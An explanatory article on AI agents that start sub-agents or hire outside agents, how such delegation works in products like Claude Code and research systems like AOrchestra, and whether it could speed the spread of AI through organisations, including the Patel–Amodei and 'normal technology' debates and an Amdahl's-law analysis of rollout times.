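# AI agents that create sub-agents and hire digital workers, and whether they speed up AI deployment

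## What are sub-agents and digital workers?

An AI agent is a language model that plans a step, carries it out through software, observes the result and repeats this process until the task is done. Since 2025, commercial agents have been able to start other agents, called sub-agents, give each one part of a job and combine the results. A digital worker is an agent that holds a lasting, defined role in an organisation and has its own accounts, memory and permissions. Some early systems also let an agent buy work from agents or people outside its organisation.

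### The agent loop

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to find every supplier contract that renews in the next three months and list the price increase each one allows. A shared folder holds forty contracts. The agent plans to list the files first, so it calls a file-search tool and observes the result. Some of the files are scans, so it adds a step to its plan to convert images to text. It then opens the contracts one at a time, records the dates and price clauses in a spreadsheet, and compares the number of rows with the number of files. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that works in this cycle of planning, acting and observing.

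Everyday usage of "agent" is looser. *45 Thoughts About Agents*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, reserves the word for a system that pursues a goal even when circumstances change, and criticizes its common use for systems that follow a script. A script for the contracts job would specify the folder, the file type and where the renewal date appears on the page, and it would fail on the first scanned contract.

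The model itself only reads and writes text. The software around it, the harness, runs the loop, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as more text. A harness can also hold an action until a person approves it, so the purchasing manager could let the agent read the whole folder freely but require approval before it emails a supplier. (Reid and colleagues use a separate word, scaffold, for the parts that connect the model to its tools. Most writers count those parts as harness.)

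Models process text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and vendors charge by the token. The context window is the limited amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the window holds the conversation so far, the contents of opened files, the output of tools and any standing instructions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A thirty-page contract might come to 20,000 tokens, so forty such contracts would come to 800,000, near or beyond the limit of many models.

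As the window fills up, Claude Code compresses the conversation into a summary, and detailed instructions from early on can get lost. If the manager began by telling the agent to ignore contracts under a certain value, that instruction might be gone by the thirtieth file. Performance can also drop well before the window is full. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026), a software engineer's guide to running several coding agents at once, describes a single agent that gets perhaps 60% of the way through a complicated change before it starts mixing up details from different steps. The figure is a practitioner's unmeasured impression, but the problem explains much of the appeal of splitting a job up.

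### Three arrangements

An agent can get help in three ways, which differ in who created the helper, how long the helper lasts and who controls it.

**An agent spawns temporary sub-agents.** The agent with the forty contracts starts four more agents and gives each one ten contracts and a note on what to extract. As the lead agent, it divides the job, assigns the parts and combines the results. Starting a new sub-agent while a job is running is called spawning. Each sub-agent has its own instructions, tools, permissions and context window, and it returns only a summary, as Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains. The lead agent therefore receives four short tables, and the text of the contracts never enters its context window. The sub-agents are no longer needed once they have returned their tables.

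A sub-agent's definition can be saved and reused after the sub-agent finishes. In Claude Code, the definition is a short text file with a name, a description, a list of permitted tools and a set of instructions. By default, each run starts with no record of the conversation that led to it.

**An agent assigns work to a standing digital worker.** Say the purchasing department runs an agent that maintains its contract register. That agent has its own login to the contract database, a record of past corrections from staff, and permission to edit the register but not to make payments. When an agent in the finance department needs renewal dates for a forecast, it asks the register agent for them. The finance agent did not create the register agent and cannot change its permissions. The register agent keeps running after it answers and also handles requests from other departments.

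Banks have agents that come close to this description. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) gives the example of a fund manager in Hong Kong who emails the American bank BNY at 2 a.m. New York time about a transfer that has not settled. An agent can read the message and pull the records. BNY and the Singaporean bank DBS use agents for back-office work and restrict what the agents may do. Anthropic sells Claude Tag, a tool that puts agents in a human team's online workspace. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people setting the strategy while Claude carries out the work.

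In these examples, people make the requests. Digital workers that take assignments from other agents are much harder to find. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups in mid-2026 and found that organisations had many agents but had not deliberately connected them across business functions.

An agent **hires** when it has work done, usually for payment, by an agent or person it did not create and does not run. For example, six of the forty contracts are in Portuguese, so the lead agent pays another company's translation agent, or a freelance translator, to translate them into English. The lead agent can reject a bad translation, but it cannot inspect how the translator worked or rewrite the translator's instructions.

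An organisation's control over agents stops at its own boundary. Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents by how much governance the agents share. When one organisation runs every agent, as it does with sub-agents and its own digital workers, it can change or stop any part of the system. When several organisations share a platform, they depend on contracts and platform rules that none of them can change alone. When strangers' agents deal with each other on the open internet, they may have no agreed rules.

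Some cases combine the arrangements. For example, the lead agent creates a digital worker if it builds a new agent with its own account and leaves it in place to check renewal dates every month. Companies have begun to use agents in this way. Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* credits Claude with helping the Japanese company Rakuten set up agents across its business functions.

Vendors use "hire" in another sense when they advertise agents under job titles and invite companies to hire an AI accountant or sales representative. Here a person buys or rents software, and no agent hires anyone. The seller may provide the agent as a service and send engineers to fit it to the customer's systems. Whether the agent then works as a digital worker depends on the role, accounts and memory the customer gives it. Most of the agent start-ups that Reid and colleagues knew of supplied tightly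 restricted agents, though the researchers thought highly autonomous agents might first find a use in start-ups.

### What deployment involves

Deployment is the work of putting a released model to regular use. A purchasing department, for example, gains nothing from a model that can read contracts until somebody does this work. Diffusion is the spread of deployment across many organisations.

Deployment starts with choosing what to use agents for. According to Reid and colleagues, two patterns dominated in mid-2026. In one, staff used agents internally for work whose output a person could review or, in the case of code, a program could test. In the other, organisations gave agents narrow, high-volume, customer-facing jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents, under strict limits. The contracts job is internal. A mistake would embarrass the department, but a buyer could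 catch it before a supplier saw it.

Somebody then has to connect the agent to the data. This was easy in the example because all forty contracts were in one folder. In a real company, some might be email attachments, and others might be in a system that the agent has no account for.

*45 Thoughts About Agents* describes a trade-off in setting permissions: giving an agent more access and interrupting it less makes it more useful but also lets it do more damage. Claude Code offers several permission settings. In manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In automatic mode, a classifier, a second program that sorts actions by risk, reviews most actions in the background and blocks the dangerous ones. An organisation has to decide which setting suits each task, and in a regulated industry it may have to justify the decision.

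Testing has to show that the agent is reliable, meaning that it succeeds on repeated attempts, so one good demonstration is not enough. The department could run the agent several times on last year's contracts, for which staff already know the right answers. Software is unusually easy to test because a program can check the output and errors appear quickly. Legal text is harder to test because, as Reid and colleagues note, checking legal work requires a qualified practitioner. Testing the agent on the price clauses would therefore take up a lawyer's time.

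Staff must also learn to work with the agent, and the workflow usually has to change. A person who just hands over pieces of an old routine can spend longer on feedback and revision than the original job took. *45 Thoughts About Agents* attributes the gains to reorganising work so that the agent can check its own results. For the register, a new rule might require the agent to copy the relevant clause next to every date, so that a buyer could confirm an entry without opening the contract.

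These steps take time even under favourable conditions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes an agent called Codex, which its own engineers took up first. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the average engineer there had moved most of their use of OpenAI products to Codex by December 2025. The legal, finance and recruiting departments reached that point about four months later, around April 2026, even though the company builds the tool and has good reason to promote it. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure how much staff used Codex, not what they achieved with it.

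Executives elsewhere also think the difficulty comes after the model is built. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, said that "adoption and embedding" would decide which firms succeed with AI, according to *BNY*, an American Banker report (Ni, 2026). Reid and colleagues reach a similar view by considering risk. They argue that the technical barrier to running an agent is low, and that whether an organisation should run one depends on whether it can govern the agent and find a use whose benefits justify the risk. Private users have no risk or compliance department to satisfy, so they can approve an agent immediately.

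### From AutoGPT to thousands of agents

The idea of an agent that delegates predates the products that made it practical. In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an open-source program that took a user's goal and prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 model repeatedly, using each answer to decide the next step. It could also start helper agents on a cheaper model. AutoGPT drew enormous attention but did little dependable work. It repeated steps, wandered from the goal and ran up charges, and the standard version of GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, less than half the length of a thirty-page contract. Models were not yet good at acting in this kind of loop. Reid and colleagues date their rapid improvement from late 2024 and credit much of it to training on tasks whose results a program can verify.

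Sub-agents reached commercial products in 2025, and by August Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code described them much as it does today. *45 Thoughts About Agents* says coding agents reached a tipping point in the second half of that year, probably when Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November. In February 2026 Claude Code added agent teams, which developers had already been improvising with scripts. Members of a team can message one another and claim tasks from a shared list, whereas ordinary sub-agents report only to the agent that started them. Anthropic released agent teams as an experiment, and its *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* says they are off by default.

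AI laboratories have run the largest groups of agents on mathematics problems. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Researchers redirected agents and passed findings between groups, and the proof arrived 88 hours after the first agents started, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without a researcher directing it, according to Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

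We need evidence about deployment itself to judge whether AI spreads faster through organisations when agents can create other agents and hire outside help. A team of agents can finish a job much faster at a company that still takes as long as ever to let agents work on its contracts.

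## Why might agents that create or hire other agents speed up AI deployment?

Deploying AI takes work, much of which people do on a computer. Agents that could do this work, and create or hire other agents to help, might shorten the time deployment takes. If each new agent could then help install the next, AI might spread through organisations faster than earlier technologies did.

### Four premises

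The argument rests on four premises:

1. Deployment needs integration labour: skilled people who fit AI to an organisation's data, software and routines. These people are scarce, and the shortage slows adoption.
2. Agents can do integration labour.
3. Companies can copy an agent cheaply, and the copies can share what each of them learns.
4. Each deployment therefore makes the next one cheaper and faster.

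Delegation strengthens the argument because a rollout involves many kinds of work. A lead agent could create sub-agents to map the company's databases, write the connecting software and run tests at the same time. If the company used an obscure accounting system, the lead agent could hire a specialist agent from the vendor. Once a set of sub-agents had worked at one company, their saved definitions could be reused at the next.

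Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers who doubt that AI will spread quickly, still report demand for workers to integrate it. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes how OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and to farmers, to set up personalised advice on pesticide use. OpenAI would have less reason to do this if its customers could easily find such engineers themselves.

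Still, the shortage of engineers may not be what holds most companies back. OpenAI has plenty of people who understand its tools, yet its legal, finance and recruiting departments adopted Codex months after its engineers did. A better test would compare companies with similar approval rules but different numbers of engineers. If the shortage is the main obstacle, companies with few engineers should deploy AI much more slowly, then catch up once agents take over the integration.

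Whether agents can do the work probably depends on the task. A program can easily check a connection to the contract database, which either returns the right records or fails, but it can't check a decision about which clauses a buyer needs to see. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. Original research is harder than most installation work, so the trials don't settle whether agents can do that work. Records of real rollouts would be more direct evidence, provided they included the hours people spent explaining the job to the agents and repairing mistakes.

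Much of the case for copying comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI. *The wisdom of Dwarkesh*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes an essay in which Patel argues that forecasters focus on how clever a single model will be and overlook the advantages that AI workers have because they are digital. A company can copy them, merge them, or distil them by training one model on another's outputs. For example, an agent that had struggled with one company's contract database could pass its notes to a thousand copies so that they wouldn't have the same trouble.

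Copies of an agent can share experience through notes only if the notes exist and the copies are allowed to read them. A bank, for example, may forbid a supplier from using lessons about the bank's systems at a competitor. A researcher could test whether shared experience helps by comparing how many corrections an agent needs at its first company and at its tenth. The underlying model would have to stay the same, because a newer model might need fewer corrections even without shared experience.

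Cost records would help show whether each deployment makes the next one cheaper, but costs could also fall just because model prices fell. They could stay flat despite real progress if the easiest customers came first and later ones were harder to serve. The most useful figures would be the weeks and staff hours needed to get from the first request to regular use, across a series of similar companies.

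A much stronger version of the argument concerns AI far more advanced than today's. Its proponents say new technologies spread slowly because experiments take time, new tools do not fit old systems, customers distrust them and regulators restrict them. They argue that experts can already reduce all of these frictions but are scarce, and that sufficiently advanced AI would end the scarcity. An AI company could set copies of its model to work as scientists, consultants, salespeople and lobbyists, all promoting that same model. In this sense the AI would deploy itself, but the argument does not require it to escape from a laboratory, because the push could come from the AI company, its customers or competition.

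The same proponents concede that frictions will matter for present systems and for the foreseeable future. They also accept that people can add friction as well as remove it, for example when a campaign group shows that a company is breaking the rules. They expect resistance to grow as AI becomes more powerful, but not by enough, because AI companies get the technology first and everyone else has to catch up.

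With that concession, the strong version of the argument makes few predictions about agents in 2026. It also treats trust and regulation too simply. A shortage of engineers disappears when engineers become cheap, but cheap AI lobbyists may not remove regulatory barriers, because if one company can afford a thousand of them, its opponents may be able to as well.

### Is an AI easier to take on than a person?

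Patel has also used the ease of copying AI to argue that its abilities are still limited. In a February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, titled *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel said that people who blame slow diffusion for AI's limited effect are offering "cope", slang for a comforting excuse.

He asked Amodei to compare AI with a new employee. A person may need months to learn how a company works, whereas an AI can read all of the company's messages and shared files in minutes. Every copy can know what the other copies know. Employers who hire people also face what economists call adverse selection. They cannot see how good an applicant is, and the applicants who are easiest to get may be the ones other employers did not want. With an AI, an employer can vet one copy and then take on as many more as it likes. Yet companies hire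 people despite these difficulties, and pay them more than $50 trillion in wages.

Patel concluded that diffusion cannot explain the slow uptake. He argued that if AI could do the work, companies would adopt it faster than they hire people, and since they don't, AI must lack some ability that people have. His main candidate is learning on the job. Patel's video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, and they keep improving. When he asks a model to choose the best clips from a transcript, it does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he has no way to coach it that lasts.

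Amodei replied with the example of Claude Code, which is easy to set up. A developer at a large company could start using it as quickly as one at a start-up, but start-ups adopt such products many months earlier. At the large company, the product has to pass legal, security and compliance reviews, and someone has to provide it to every developer. Executives who don't work closely with AI have to decide that it is worth spending $50 million. They then have to explain to people two levels below them why the tool helps and how 3,000 developers will get it.

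Amodei said that large companies were adopting Claude Code much faster than they typically adopt new technology. Some customers find the product so useful that they take shortcuts in their usual procurement. Amodei expected AI to spread faster than any previous technology, but he did not think even a vastly more capable AI would be "infinitely compelling".

Comparing large companies with start-ups is useful because both can buy the same product, so a difference in the AI's ability cannot by itself explain why one group adopts it later. Ability may still explain part of the delay. A start-up's software is new and small, while a large company may depend on thirty-year-old programs full of undocumented exceptions, so the same model might be good enough for the start-up but not for the large company.

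Another objection to Patel's view is that companies would surely go on finding uses for existing models for years, even if AI laboratories never released another. If so, some of today's shortfall must come from slow diffusion. Amodei made a similar point in 2025 on the podcast Cheeky Pint, telling Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that even if models stopped improving, they had huge unused potential at banks and insurers. He said that companies of 10,000 or 100,000 people take time to change, and he thought programmers adopted AI early because they are close to the people who develop it and are used to new tools. Amodei sells these models, so he has an interest in blaming his customers' procedures rather than his product.

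By the end, Patel accepted that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown, and Amodei agreed that current models fall well short of his "country of geniuses in a data center". They still disagreed about how much of the delay comes from slow diffusion and how much from the models' limits. Amodei cited Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year to $9–10 billion in 2025, as a sign that diffusion is fast but has limits. But revenue measures spending, and a company can spend a great deal on an agent it is still testing.

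If Patel is right that AI cannot learn on the job, agents will be bad at integrating AI into companies, because that work is largely learning how each company operates. If Amodei is right, agents could do the integration well, but companies would still have to wait for legal review.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delays to last much longer than Amodei does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They divide the process into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. During diffusion, organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of the product.

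Narayanan, in a slide version of the essay, gives an example from programming. Language models lead to AI code editors, then to individuals who build simple apps for themselves, and in the end to extreme personalisation. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in a laboratory may do little to hasten the last one. (By "deployment" Narayanan and Kapoor mean the release of a capability in a product, which can be almost instant. Connecting an agent to a company's data and retraining the staff belong to adoption and diffusion in their scheme.)

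Their objection to self-deployment is that the main obstacles lie outside the AI, so improving the AI does not remove them. One obstacle is safety. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay in Second Thoughts, repeats their example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A hospital has to try such a tool on its own patients to discover these failures, which takes time no matter how quickly an agent installs the software.

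Another obstacle is knowledge that nobody has written down. An agent may read a company's files in minutes, as Patel says, but the files may not mention that one supplier always accepts late notice, or that the finance director expects a phone call before any large renewal. Somebody has to tell the agent these things, or it will learn them by making mistakes.

Agents can also speed up steps that weren't causing the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI often takes on parts of a workflow that earlier software has already made efficient. The slow parts stay slow because of regulation or other outside constraints. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, and a shortage of people who can install new software doesn't fully explain this.

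Economic history gives them some support. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam power came only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. Businesses also had to reorganise to get the full benefits, moving workers into factories for steam and rebuilding production lines for electricity. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Krugman, in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, that technologies of this kind rarely have a big effect until companies rethink how they do business and retrain their workers.

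Past technologies are a better guide to how much reorganisation AI will require than to how long that reorganisation will take, because agents can help with it. Unlike a steam engine, an agent can draft a new procedure, write the software for it and prepare the training material.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their position as AI has improved. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In November, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. They also criticised people who treat such limits as permanent. If clinical trials hold up new medicines, for example, the next step is to ask how to make trials faster.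 This brings them a little closer to the self-deployment argument, since agents could presumably help with such reforms, but institutions would still have to choose to make them.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious. While hospitals deliberated over sepsis tools, doctors began to consult ChatGPT on their own, 76% of them according to one study the reply cites. They needed no integration project, because AI is so general and so similar to a human assistant that a doctor can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

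The spread of private chatbot use, however, is weak evidence about how fast agents will spread. A doctor can ask a chatbot a question without giving it an account, access to patient records or the power to order a test. An agent acting for a hospital needs all of these, and only the hospital can grant them. The AI Futures Project also expects AI laboratories to use superintelligent AI to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape, but concedes that industry has more barriers, especially where AI needs robots and refitted factories. The red-tape claim is again the strong version of the self-deployment argument, and it depends on AI that companies do not yet have.

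*Lab vs. Life* suggests two replies that fit present agents better. Companies had to reorganise jobs around earlier technologies, but AI may be flexible enough to adapt to the job. Bold companies may also out-compete cautious ones, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. AI would then spread even if cautious companies never approved anything faster, because they would lose customers to the bold ones. This could happen quickly in marketing or software, but a new bank needs a licence, which brings many of the approvals with it.

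Other critics think the dispute is mainly about how capable AI will become. In the blog post *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI could not do anything a person can, including managing other AIs. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two main camps jointly predicted that diffusion would stay fairly gradual until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people do, faster and cheaper, and can coordinate as well as the best of them. Until then, industries would hand over tasks slowly, as they became convinced that AI was reliable and built the systems to use it. Both camps also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use within a decade.

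The two camps' joint forecast was that AI short of strong AGI would be unable to work on its own for long periods. That part of the forecast looked out of date about a year later, when agents reproduced the Fermat proof without a researcher directing them. Diffusion may still be gradual, as the camps predicted, because a mathematical proof doesn't require the access to company systems, such as payroll, that other work does. But agents' inability to work alone for long periods is no longer a good reason to expect gradual diffusion.

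### How much time could agents save?

The work that agents do not speed up limits how much faster they can make deployment. In a hypothetical rollout, a company needs 24 weeks of integration work and then 16 weeks of approvals and staff retraining to put an agent into regular use, or 40 weeks in total. If agents do the integration ten times faster, it takes 2.4 weeks, and the whole rollout takes 18.4 weeks, about 2.2 times faster. Even if integration took no time, the rollout would still take 16 weeks, so it could be at most 2.5 times faster unless agents also shortened the approvals or retraining.

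Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If agents speed up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). In the example, *p* is 24/40, or 0.6.

| Speed of integration | Integration (weeks) | Approvals and retraining (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 24 | 16 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 2 times faster | 12 | 16 | 28 | 1.43 |
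| 10 times faster | 2.4 | 16 | 18.4 | 2.17 |
| 100 times faster | 0.24 | 16 | 16.24 | 2.46 |
| Instant | 0 | 16 | 16 | 2.50 |

Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speedup saves only about two more weeks, and the company might save as much time by holding one committee meeting earlier.

Amodei gave Collison a real case with the same structure. The drug company Novo Nordisk normally took about nine weeks to write a clinical study report, which sets out a trial's results. Claude could write one in five minutes, after which a person needed a few days to check it. Nine weeks is 45 working days, so the writing became thousands of times faster. If the check took three days, the whole job became 15 times faster, and checking took nearly all of the remaining time. The figures come from the company that sells Claude and describe one task in a finished deployment.

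Amodei has also applied Amdahl's law to his own company. He told Patel that coding models were giving an overall speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. For the gain to keep growing, he said, Anthropic had to remove everything that still prevented AI from completing the whole cycle of work.

The limit of 2.5 applies to the length of one rollout, but diffusion also depends on how many rollouts can happen at once. Suppose a team of integrators handles one company at a time. Cutting each integration from 24 weeks to 2.4 lets the team finish more than 20 a year instead of about two. Each company's rollout is only 2.2 times faster, but ten times as many companies can start. If companies are queuing for integrators, as the argument's first premise implies, agents could speed up diffusion by more than the table suggests. If the companies are waiting for their own lawyers,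 the extra capacity will go unused.

Overlapping the stages also changes the result. Suppose a company retrains its staff during the integration, and retraining takes six of the 16 weeks. Without agents, the rollout then takes 34 weeks, with 24 for integration and ten for approvals. If integration is ten times faster, it takes only 2.4 weeks, but the retraining still takes six and the approvals ten, so the rollout takes 16 weeks. This is shorter than it would be without the overlap, but the gain from agents falls to about 2.1.

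Agents could probably shorten some of the 16 weeks as well. Suppose the original sequence includes six weeks of preparing documents for lawyers, security reviewers and the procurement office, four weeks of waiting for decisions and six weeks of retraining. Narayanan suggests sorting such work by whether people can specify it precisely. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), he expects AI to take over any task that people can specify precisely and people to keep the rest, including deciding what to do next.

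Much of the document work is easy to specify. An agent can answer a security questionnaire, compare a vendor's contract with the company's standard terms and draft the case for the budget. If agents also did this work ten times faster, it would take 0.6 weeks instead of six, and the whole rollout would take 13 weeks, about 3.1 times faster than at the start. The maximum speedup would then be fourfold, because ten weeks of waiting and retraining would remain.

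The four weeks of waiting are harder to cut. A security officer who receives a perfect questionnaire still has to decide whether the company should accept the risk. Agents may even lengthen the queue. If preparing a request takes only an afternoon, every department can submit one, and the same officer could have ten rollouts to review in the same number of hours. The company could save time by letting an agent approve low-risk requests and send only the rest to the officer. But someone would have to be accountable for the agent's approvals, and a bank would have to convince its regulator that the arrangement was sound.

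Persuading people inside a company is hard to automate for a similar reason. An agent can write a different explanation for each of the 3,000 developers in Amodei's example, but the executive who approves spending $50 million has to be convinced, and may want to see the tool succeed in one department first.

Agents could help with the six weeks of retraining by tutoring staff individually and answering their questions as they work. They could also reduce how much the purchasing staff have to learn, for example by keeping the contract register in its old layout and sending queries by email. But the large gains from steam and electricity came after companies reorganised their work. A department that fits the agent into its old routine may have it running several weeks sooner but benefit less from it.

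## How does an agent create sub-agents and divide work among them?

A lead agent starts a sub-agent with a tool call, the same kind of action it uses to open a file. The call contains a written brief, which the harness uses to start a new run of a model. When the run ends, the harness returns the run's final message to the lead agent as the result of the call.

According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

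### The four parts of a sub-agent

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes any agent in four parts, written (*I*, *C*, *T*, *M*). The instruction (*I*) states the task and what counts as finishing it. The context (*C*) is the background the agent needs, such as results from earlier steps. The tools (*T*) limit what the agent can do, and the model (*M*) is the language model that runs it.

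The lead agent in the AOrchestra system has only two possible actions. "Delegate" starts a sub-agent built from four parts, and "Finish" ends the job with an answer. The lead agent can't open a file or run a command itself, so it uses its whole context window for planning and for the results that sub-agents return. Lead agents in commercial products can usually do some of the work themselves.

Many earlier systems fixed the roles in advance. MetaGPT, for example, gave its agents roles such as product manager and architect and made them follow a set procedure for writing software. This works until a job needs a specialist that nobody defined. AOrchestra's lead agent instead defines all four parts of a sub-agent anew for each piece of work.

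Claude Code combines the two approaches. According to Anthropic's documentation, the lead agent chooses among saved sub-agent definitions by reading their descriptions. It still writes the specific task and can choose a different model each time. A sub-agent gets most of the lead agent's tools unless its definition restricts them.

### A review of ten contracts

Suppose the purchasing manager picks ten of the department's forty supplier contracts and asks an agent which ones to renegotiate first. The agent lists the files and finds ten contracts, plus an amendment to one of them. It splits the job by contract, because each one can be read without the other nine. The ranking has to wait until the terms of all ten are known.

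This order determines how much time the agent can save. If nine of the contracts take four minutes each to read, the tenth takes twelve, and planning and ranking take three minutes each, one agent working alone would need 54 minutes. With ten sub-agents reading at once, the job takes 18 minutes: three to plan, twelve to read the longest contract and three to rank. These steps form the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. An eleventh reader would save no time unless the lead agent divided up the longest contract.

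The lead agent then writes a brief for each sub-agent. For contract 7, a poor scan with an amendment, the brief might look like this:

| Part | What the lead agent supplies |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Find the renewal date, the last day to give notice and the largest price increase allowed at renewal. Copy the clause that supports each answer and give its page number. Write "not found" if the contract does not settle a point. |
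| Context | The 2024 amendment replaces clause 12. The manager counts inflation-linked rises as price increases. |
| Tools | Open these two files and convert scanned pages to text. No editing and no email. |
| Model | A strong model, because the scan is poor. Cheaper models read the cleanly typed contracts. |

The sub-agent reads both files and returns perhaps 300 tokens. It reports that the contract renews on 1 March, that the department must give notice by 1 December, and that the amended clause 12 lets the price rise by inflation plus two percentage points. It also includes the three clauses and a warning that page 14 is illegible. AOrchestra's sub-agents return similar results, typically a short summary, any relevant files, and error messages if something failed.

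The sub-agent might not be able to tell whether the notice period counts calendar days or working days. Claude Code's sub-agents don't have the tool to ask the user questions, so this one would have to make an assumption or include the doubt in its report. If the lead agent needs to know about doubts, it should ask for them in the instruction.

When the results arrive, the lead agent checks that it has all ten and that each answers all three questions. It can also search each contract for the clauses its sub-agent copied. If a clause isn't in the file, the sub-agent misread or invented it, and the lead agent can give the contract to a new sub-agent. The search would not catch a wrong answer if the sub-agent copied a real clause but overlooked a later one that capped the increase.

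Contract 7 also requires unplanned work. The size of its increase depends on inflation, so the lead agent starts another sub-agent to look up the latest figure. The lead agent needs that figure before it can rank the ten contracts. It should also tell the manager about page 14.

### What a summary leaves out

The lead agent in the example receives about 3,000 tokens of reports instead of about 200,000 tokens of contracts, which leaves plenty of room for the manager's original instructions. Each sub-agent benefits too. The one reading contract 7 can't confuse its clause 12 with another supplier's, because no other supplier's clause 12 is in its context window.

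The drawback is that the lead agent learns only what it asked about. Contract 4 might forbid the company to buy from anyone else, which would matter in a renegotiation, but a sub-agent told to report dates and prices has no reason to mention it. Connections between contracts are even easier to miss. If contracts 3 and 8 are with two subsidiaries of one supplier, a buyer could negotiate them together, but each sub-agent saw only one of them. A lead agent can reduce the problem by asking for "anything else a buyer should know" and by reopening the original files when a summary looks odd, though both use up some of the space that delegation saved.

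Sub-agents can also do worse when the lead agent passes them too little context or too much. Ruan and colleagues varied only this context in a test on 50 questions from GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches and work with files. The system answered 86% of the questions correctly when sub-agents received only an instruction, 84% when they also received the lead agent's entire history, and 96% when the lead agent selected what to pass on. However, the paper's breakdown by difficulty implies 92% for the selection and 84% for both alternatives, a gap of only four questions. The researchers attribute the difference to sub-agents lacking clues from earlier steps when they received no context, and having to work around irrelevant material when they received all of it.

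Claude Code can also start a "fork", a sub-agent that inherits the whole conversation. A fork is useful when the background is hard to summarise, for example after the manager has spent an hour explaining the history of each supplier.

### How well AOrchestra performed

Ruan and colleagues compared AOrchestra with four other agent systems on GAIA, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Verified. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests whether agents can complete tasks from the command line, and SWE-Bench Verified tests whether they can fix real bugs in open-source software. The table gives the percentage of tasks AOrchestra solved on the first attempt, followed by the best rival's score.

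| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (165 tasks) | 80.0 vs 66.1 | 67.9 vs 63.6 | 60.6 vs 54.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (70 tasks) | 52.9 vs 34.3 | 31.4 vs 30.0 | 35.7 vs 34.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (100 tasks) | 82.0 vs 64.0 | 76.0 vs 84.0 | 70.0 vs 68.0 |

With Gemini 3 Flash, AOrchestra beat the best rival by an average of about 17 points. Its results in the other two columns are much less impressive. It lost to a simple coding agent on one benchmark, and it won on Terminal-Bench by one task each time. The comparison in those columns also favoured AOrchestra, because its lead agent still ran on Gemini 3 Flash and only the sub-agents used the named model.

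Another test better isolates the lead agent's effect. A basic agent running on Gemini 3 Flash solved 29% of the Terminal-Bench tasks by itself. When AOrchestra's lead agent divided the tasks and gave the parts to sub-agents of the same kind, the score rose to 49%.

Delegation also cost more. On GAIA, AOrchestra with Gemini 3 Flash cost $0.79 per question, compared with $0.07 for the basic agent. But cheap sub-agents were sometimes good value. With DeepSeek sub-agents, AOrchestra scored 68% at $0.14 per question, while a single agent on the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54% at $0.19. All these models are now well behind the best, so the exact scores matter less than how much the benefit of delegation varied between models.

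### Sub-agents, teams and workflows

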